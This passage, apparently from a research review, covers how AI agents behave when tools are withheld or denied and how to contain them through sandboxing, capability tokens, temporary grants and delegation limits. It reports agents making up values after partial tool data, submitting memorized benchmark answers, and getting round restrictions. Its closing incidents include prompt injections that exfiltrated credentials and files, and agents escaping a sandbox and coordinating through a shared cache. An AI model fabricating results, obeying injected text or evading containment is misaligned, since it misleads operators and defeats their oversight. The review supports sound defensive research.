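The tasks behind these rows differed, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a further test in which the same tool always failed at the same point. Agents invented a result in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. Partial data is easier to mistake for a complete answer than an explicit message that there is no data. In one run, an agent received half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

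Agents rarely questioned incomplete or damaged data. When a fault had returned such data, they repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. A prompt telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced the rate of made-up values after a "permission denied" error from 15% to 6%. It didn't lower the rate after incomplete data, because agents can't report gaps they haven't noticed. That rate was 38% without the prompt and 40% with it.

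Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that compares the numbers in an answer with the tools' output, recalculates some totals and uses a second model to check for other problems. It cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% after incomplete data. With incomplete data, the monitor usually had no error to react to, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

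None of these runs removed a tool from the list. Removing a tool should make fabrication less likely, because an absent tool returns no misleading data, but the models in the study by Cheng and colleagues still often answered without the tools they needed. The results apply more directly to narrow read access. Suppose a credential lets an agent see only one region's orders, and a manager asks for the company's total sales. The query returns partial data without an error, so the agent may present the region's total as the company's. The tool could prevent this by labelling the result as restricted, but the label would reveal that more data exists.

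### When finding another route is the right answer

Other researchers reward agents for getting around a missing tool. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 shopping tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the whole library, so it has to search for the tools it needs. In the harder settings, the environment blocks some tools and silently puts replacements in the search results. For example, a search for a tool that checks a refund's status might return one that only produces an error, one that gives a nonsensical status, or one that checks the order's status instead.

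At least one workable route always remains, and the agent has to find it. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks when nothing was blocked and about 30% when only one route remained. When that route was also the longest, the model solved 11.4%. Agents had particular trouble when a replacement failed without an error message.

Agents may still be able to find simple detours despite the low scores. Every task in PlanBench-XL requires at least five different tools even by the shortest route, whereas a single call to a second tool was enough in the scenarios that Lian and colleagues built. PlanBench-XL also suggests using its environment to train agents. Such training could make agents better at completing legitimate work, but also at getting around a restriction that they don't recognize as one.

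The studies therefore disagree about how an agent should respond when it can't use a tool:

| Study | What happens to the tool | Is there another route? | Response that earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | It disappears | Almost never | Stopping |
| AgentAbstain, missing tools | It disappears | No | Declining or asking |
| Kaynar and colleagues | It fails or returns bad data | Yes, by design | The right answer by any valid route |
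| PlanBench-XL | A replacement appears in its place | Yes, always | The right answer by a remaining route |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the agent has another way to do the task. In AgentAbstain, the model that judges replies is told not to count a workaround for a missing tool as abstaining, but those tasks are supposed to have no genuine workaround. In the same benchmark, an agent whose tool fails during a task is supposed to use a safe substitute if there is one. For instance, an agent that can't forward an email may read the message and send its contents in a new one.

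None of the four studies includes a task where the agent could take another route against the operator's wishes. One experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows why this matters. In most of their runs, an agent that met a locked file could not change the file's permissions. When they lifted that limit on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a "permission denied" error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Unlocking the file was right in this experiment because the lock was a simulated fault, but the same step would have bypassed a real restriction if an administrator had locked the file on purpose.

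These studies also don't test CLI Agent Harness's claim that a refusal is more dangerous than a missing tool. To test it, researchers would have to keep a second route open and compare agents whose calls to the first tool are refused with agents that never had that tool. They would also have to tell some of the agents that the operator had withheld the tool deliberately.

The host can also affect how often an agent stops. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven existing benchmarks to one common host and kept each benchmark's own definition of success. One of them, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, includes requests that none of the available tools can serve. On those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 93.7% in the original setup to 77.7% on the common host, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's stayed at about 80%. Operators would therefore still have to test a model on their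 own host, even if they have read that it usually stops when it lacks a tool.

### When removing a tool removes the effect

Removing a tool prevents an effect if the remaining tools can't produce it, whether or not the agent tries. In the sample that annotators checked for Cheng and colleagues, removing the critical tools made about 95% of tasks impossible. That figure probably overstates how well removal works in general, because the researchers selected tasks in which three models all relied on the same tools. It also comes from tests with fixed lists of specialized tools, whereas many working agents have a command line.

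*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes an inventory of one coding agent's tools, taken from inside the agent, that distinguishes ten effects. Removing every tool named for an effect still left 5 of the 10 within reach through the command line, a single general-purpose tool. This share comes from one agent and depends on how the effects are divided up, so it isn't an estimate for coding agents in general.

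The inventory also shows that an initial tool list may reveal little about what an agent can do. Only 30% of the agent's tools were visible at the start of the session, and the agent could load others later. The agent could already produce all ten effects, because the command line was available from the beginning. Someone who reviewed only the initial list would have underestimated what the agent could do.

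The shop that withheld its refund tool faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent might pay the customer through the supplier tool, load a payment connector from a catalogue, or ask an accounting agent to issue the refund. To find out whether refunds are really out of reach, start with the agent's current tools, $T_0$, and repeatedly add whatever those tools make available:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k \cup \mathrm{add}(T_k).$$

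Here $\mathrm{add}(T_k)$ contains the tools that an agent with $T_k$ could load itself, and those that it could get another agent to use on its behalf. With a finite catalogue, the set eventually stops growing. Call the final set $T^*$, and let $\mathrm{Eff}(T^*)$ be every effect that some sequence of calls to those tools could produce. The shop has withheld an effect $x$ only if

$$x \notin \mathrm{Eff}(T^*).$$

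Like Miller's upper bound on authority, this test covers the worst case, in which the agent loads every tool it can and other agents do whatever it asks. The shop can shorten the analysis by closing the catalogue during the task, or by giving helpers only tools that the main agent also has.

Nobody can list every program that an agent might write and run from a command line, so the operator has to work out what the agent can do from the account it runs under, the files and credentials it can read, and the network addresses it can contact. If none of those gives access to a payment system, the agent can't issue a refund with any command.

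An operator can also give the agent the request and check whether the effect occurred, as Lian and colleagues did when they checked the disk for the customer list. The shop would check the bank records instead of relying on the agent's reply. A clean result shows only that the agent didn't find a route in those runs, so the shop still needs to analyze what its tools can reach.

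## The cost in useful work, and designs that combine both

An agent that can't reach a payment system can't issue refunds, but it may also fail at work its operator wanted done. Restrictions leave some tasks unfinished and make others take more resources. If the host asks a person to approve exceptions, that takes their time and attention too.

### Coding agents under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost for coding agents. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, takes 89 command-line tasks from the existing benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and runs each under three policies:

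- **Open:** the agent has administrator ("root") rights, can write to any file and can contact any site.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the same network access.
- **Strict:** the agent is an ordinary user with further privileges removed. It can write only in its workspace and some temporary and cache directories, and can contact only a fixed list of about 205 internet domains.

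The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. Twelve agents, each a model paired with a host such as Codex or Claude Code, attempted every task three times under each policy. Under the strict policy, all twelve completed fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16.0% to 167.3% more to run. The table shows five of the agents.

| Model | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Added cost, strict |
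|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept more of its success than any other agent but spent far more to do so. For most agents, losing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. Average success across all twelve agents fell from 73.7% to 61.4% at the non-root level and to 59.4% under the strict policy. A company that already runs its agents as ordinary users would have lost about two more percentage points on this benchmark by adopting the strict policy.

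The strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them required the agent to write to protected directories, for instance to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a model- and data-sharing site that was not on the list. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 tasks could still be solved. On those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

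An operator can predict much of this loss of useful work before running an agent. In 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the other 32, the researchers had to write new solutions that complied with the policy, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could replay known solutions to its own tasks under a proposed policy to see which ones fail.

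### How the blocked agents behaved

The agents were not told about the policy. They saw its limits as runtime failures, such as a bare error code from a blocked site or a message that a directory was read-only. Lian and colleagues had found that agents carry on after an unexplained failure much as they do after a technical fault. These agents also kept going: on the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

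Davidovich and colleagues read 200 transcripts of GPT-5.6 Luna working on two tasks under the strict policy. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. They attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. The agent still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

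Many workarounds were legitimate. When agents couldn't download a statistics package from its usual servers, they tried other sites until they found it in an approved Ubuntu repository. The policy restricted where software could come from, and the agents obeyed it. But if the operator had meant to ban the package itself, the agents would have gotten around the ban by the same persistence.

In 13 runs of the task that needed the Hugging Face file, agents passed by submitting the exact expected number. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent never obtained the data. It may have memorized the answer, and the benchmark checked only the number.

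Boundary-Bench measures how much useful work agents lose under restrictions, but not how much security the restrictions add. The losses it reports are smaller than CaMeL's in the AgentDojo replications, but the tasks and restrictions differ too much for a direct comparison. It also doesn't test whether explaining the policy clearly would have saved the agents time.

### The objection that restricted agents are useless

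In Oso's post *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose*, chief executive Graham Neray objects to withholding tools. He argues that a company that turns off its agent's sending tool has secured the agent "by making it not an agent", and he calls the results "impotent agents". Oso sells authorization software, including the remedy the post recommends, so it has an interest in finding the alternatives inadequate.

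Neray's example is a lawyer whose agent can read and send mail. The agent must not pass one client's information to anyone outside that client's conversation. Without a sending tool, it can't leak anything by mail, but it also can't send follow-ups or arrange meetings. Neray would keep the tool but, once the agent reads an email, allow it to send only to that email's participants.

This objection applies to removing a whole tool, and replacing the tool with a narrower function largely answers it. The bound `reply(body)` function from the discussion of object capabilities sends only to the participants in one thread, so it lets the lawyer's agent do the same things that Neray's policy would allow. Neray also overstates the case against read-only agents, which could still find documents and draft replies for the lawyer to send.

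Neither approach preserves every useful task. Suppose Neray's restrictions simply accumulate. If $M_t$ is the set of emails the agent has read by time $t$ and $P(m)$ is the set of people on email $m$, the permitted recipients are

$$R_t = \bigcap_{m \in M_t} P(m).$$

After the agent reads separate emails from two clients, only the lawyer is likely to remain in $R_t$, so the agent can't answer either client. The host could start a fresh session for each thread, with its own `reply` function and no memory of the other client. But an agent that has to compare the two clients' cases can't work in separate sessions, and someone has to decide what it may send after reading both.

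### Approval fatigue

A host can avoid some of these losses by asking a person to approve doubtful calls. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many approvals were mistakes.

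Approval prompts also delay the work. Oso describes users who give an agent a long task, switch to something else, and return to find that it had stopped after three steps to ask whether it could read some documentation. Users who stay at the screen to approve a hundred client emails soon stop reading them.

Fixed limits can remove the need for many of these decisions. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that lets Claude Code write in its workspace but denies network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic also built a mode in which a model makes some of the decisions. It catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run.

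Approval also depends on what the user understands. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read a shell command. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, often can't. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork's agent code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can access only the folders the user has chosen. This limit applies regardless of how the user would have answered an approval prompt.

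### PORTICO's temporary grants

An agent may need a file for ten minutes of a two-hour task. If the host withholds the file, the agent can't complete the task, but if the host grants access at the start, the file stays exposed for the full two hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a gate for coding agents that grants access on request and withdraws it afterwards.

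PORTICO distinguishes four nested sets of operations:

$$A_{\text{avail}} \supseteq A_{\text{reach}} \supseteq A_{\text{adm}} \supseteq V.$$

$A_{\text{avail}}$ contains everything the installed tools could do. $A_{\text{reach}}$ leaves out operations on resources that the sandbox blocks. $A_{\text{adm}}$ keeps only what the task's written contract allows now or could allow under a later grant, and $V$ is what the agent can execute now. The model is given handles for the operations in $V$ and a way to request more, though making a request doesn't execute any operation.

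In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second:

1. The agent starts with handles for the first file, its test file and the test command.
2. It requests the second file. The contract lists that file as a permitted extension, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and editing it.
3. The agent edits the second file, and the tests pass.
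4. PORTICO removes the temporary handles from the model's tools. If the agent uses one again, PORTICO rejects the call.

The agent can't extend or renew a grant by saying it needs more time. PORTICO ends grants in response to trusted events, such as a test result from a process that PORTICO launched, and ignores the model's claims. The agent can never access a file of packaging notes, because the contract doesn't list it as an extension.

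Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B. In 37 coding tasks, many of which needed something outside the initial set of handles, the agent succeeded in 21% of runs when it could not request more, 87% with temporary grants, and 97% under a broad, fixed list of permissions. These results support both sides of the argument about usefulness, since a short list that never changed prevented most of the work and narrow grants recovered most of what was lost. The agent stayed within its contract in every run with the grants, compared with 92% of runs under the broad list.

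Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawal by comparing PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never ended them. When the agent tried to reread a file after its grant should have ended, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works, but because the result follows from the design, it doesn't show how often agents misuse old access. In 42 further tests on real software projects, the agents finished all the tasks when grants stayed open, but only 31 when PORTICO ended them. Some contracts closed access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

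Santos-Grueiro also compared hiding forbidden operations with showing them and refusing calls, by testing PORTICO against a version that kept its checks but let the model see a broad range of operations. The checks stopped every forbidden operation from running in both versions. With the broad view, the agent made more blocked attempts in one set of tasks (84 compared with 67) but fewer in another (39 compared with 48). Hiding the operations therefore had no consistent effect on how often the agent tried something forbidden.

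### AgentCap's tokens and argument checks

AgentCap's signed tokens grant authority for even shorter periods than PORTICO's handles. In the sample banking policy in *AGENTCAP*, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and allows only one call. The model must also declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill, and must already have a token for checking the balance.

A short-lived token doesn't help if the attacker has chosen the recipient. AgentCap therefore records where values came from and refuses a protected argument if it appears only in untrusted content. For example, it can allow a payment to Alice if both the user and an invoice name her, but it refuses if only the invoice does, unless the policy's author has marked that field as trusted. ScopeGate instead needs a list of approved recipients in advance.

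Refusals also reduce what the agent can do next. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8, and every refusal multiplies it by 0.7:

$$0.8 \to 0.56 \to 0.392 \to 0.274.$$

By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second refusal and all its permissions after the third. The sample policy is stricter because it requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. Each normal call closes only 1% of the remaining gap to a score of 1, so after one refusal an agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone again. Unlike refusal memory, which blocks a repeated effect, this score can also block unrelated work after an honest mistake.

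The evaluation covered the full AgentDojo benchmark, in a later version with 949 attack cases, and 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks finished under attack, without → with | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
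| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | 2.0 points |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap in the same AgentDojo test with GPT-4o, but its agent finished 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. A model wrote Progent's policies during each task, whereas people wrote AgentCap's beforehand from the tool definitions and the benchmark's task descriptions. A company whose employees ask for things nobody anticipated would find it harder to write policies as good as AgentCap's.

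Some of the remaining attacks only needed the agent to write a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it didn't mark as untrusted. Each condition ran only once, and no attacker adapted to the defense. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since issuing or checking a token took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

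### DelegateGuard and the limits of permission

When an agent passes part of its work to a helper, it also passes on some of its authority. DelegateGuard records that authority as a grant with a holder, a purpose, permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, and a limit on further delegation. A helper's grant can be narrower than its parent's but never broader. If the user cancels the parent's task, every grant below it stops working, so a helper that becomes active after the cancellation can't continue.

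*DelegateGuard* reports tests on five office workflows, including a contract summary and a code review. In 45 attacked runs with Qwen2.5-7B, secrets leaked in 38 without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 matching runs that were not attacked. In a related test, a fixed list of permitted destinations gave the same leak rate, but it allowed helpers to act after their task had been cancelled and to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten attempts to do either.

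All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review. The agent knew about an unpublished security flaw and was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard allowed it to post comments, so it also allowed comments that revealed the flaw.

The paper proves that no gate of this kind can avoid the problem. Suppose the gate's decision $g$ depends on the holder $h$, purpose $p$, operation $o$, data labels $L$, destination $s$ and the chain of grants $c$, but not on a message's content or length. Let $x$ be a harmless message and $y$ a message that contains a secret. If both have the same recorded properties, then

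$$g(h,p,o,L,s,c;\,x) = g(h,p,o,L,s,c;\,y).$$

A gate that lets the agent post $x$ must also let it post $y$, and anyone who can read the destination then learns the secret. The proof assumes that the agent has the secret and an authorized channel that outsiders can observe. Removing either one prevents the leak, but an agent that reviews code may need both.

Checking messages helps only if the checker can distinguish a leak from legitimate work. A monitor that blocked every message containing a secret marker stopped all the leaks, but agents finished only 20% of their ordinary tasks, because users were often entitled to the marked information. Real secrets carry no marker, and an agent can reword them. A trusted person or program must decide which facts the agent may publish, or the host must limit the message to fixed fields, as Silverlock's accounting summary does.

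DelegateGuard also depends on the initial grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the gate worked exactly as before.

### Isolation, a short tool list, then checks

These designs suggest an order for combining omission and denial. Isolation comes first, so that no call bypasses the gate, followed by a short list of narrow tools, and then checks on the values and effects that those tools still allow. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, similarly distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, but nothing limited whose reservation it could change.

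For the lawyer's mail agent, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What the host does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs the agent without saved passwords and lets it contact only the mail gateway | The agent misuses the gateway |
| Short tool list | Offers search within one client's mail and `reply` in one thread | The agent attaches the wrong document |
| Check on values and effects | Allows attachments only from that client's folder | The agent writes something confidential in the reply |
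| Review of content | Asks the lawyer to approve replies that discuss privileged material | The lawyer misses it |

The lawyer gets a prompt only for the cases that the other layers can't settle, which should leave more attention for each one.

A February 2026 exercise at Anthropic shows why a system needs more than one of these layers. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, neither the user nor the model had an obvious reason to object. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

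In the other case, those limits held and data still got out. Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was approved. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there. It fixed the flaw with a check that accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine, so the host now controls both where a request goes and whose credentials it uses.

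Isolation can also hide the agent from the people who need to watch it. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Agents that share a channel

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Green (2026) describes a problem that isolating each agent separately doesn't solve. Green discusses agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems whose only permitted route to the network was a server for downloading software packages. The agents found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet, and turned it into a message board where they divided up work. The isolation therefore depended on the security of the server itself.

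Green's second argument would apply even if that server had kept the agents off the internet. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Email, Slack or shared documents could connect personal agents in the same way. An injected instruction could then spread like a computer worm if each agent that read it passed it on.

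Miller's rule about connectivity also applies to text. Two agents that can't use each other's tools are still connected if one can write where the other reads, as in Alhindi's payments team. If the lawyer's agent saves notes in a folder that the firm's billing agent reads, an instruction in a client's email could lead to a false invoice. Giving each agent its own folder would break that link.
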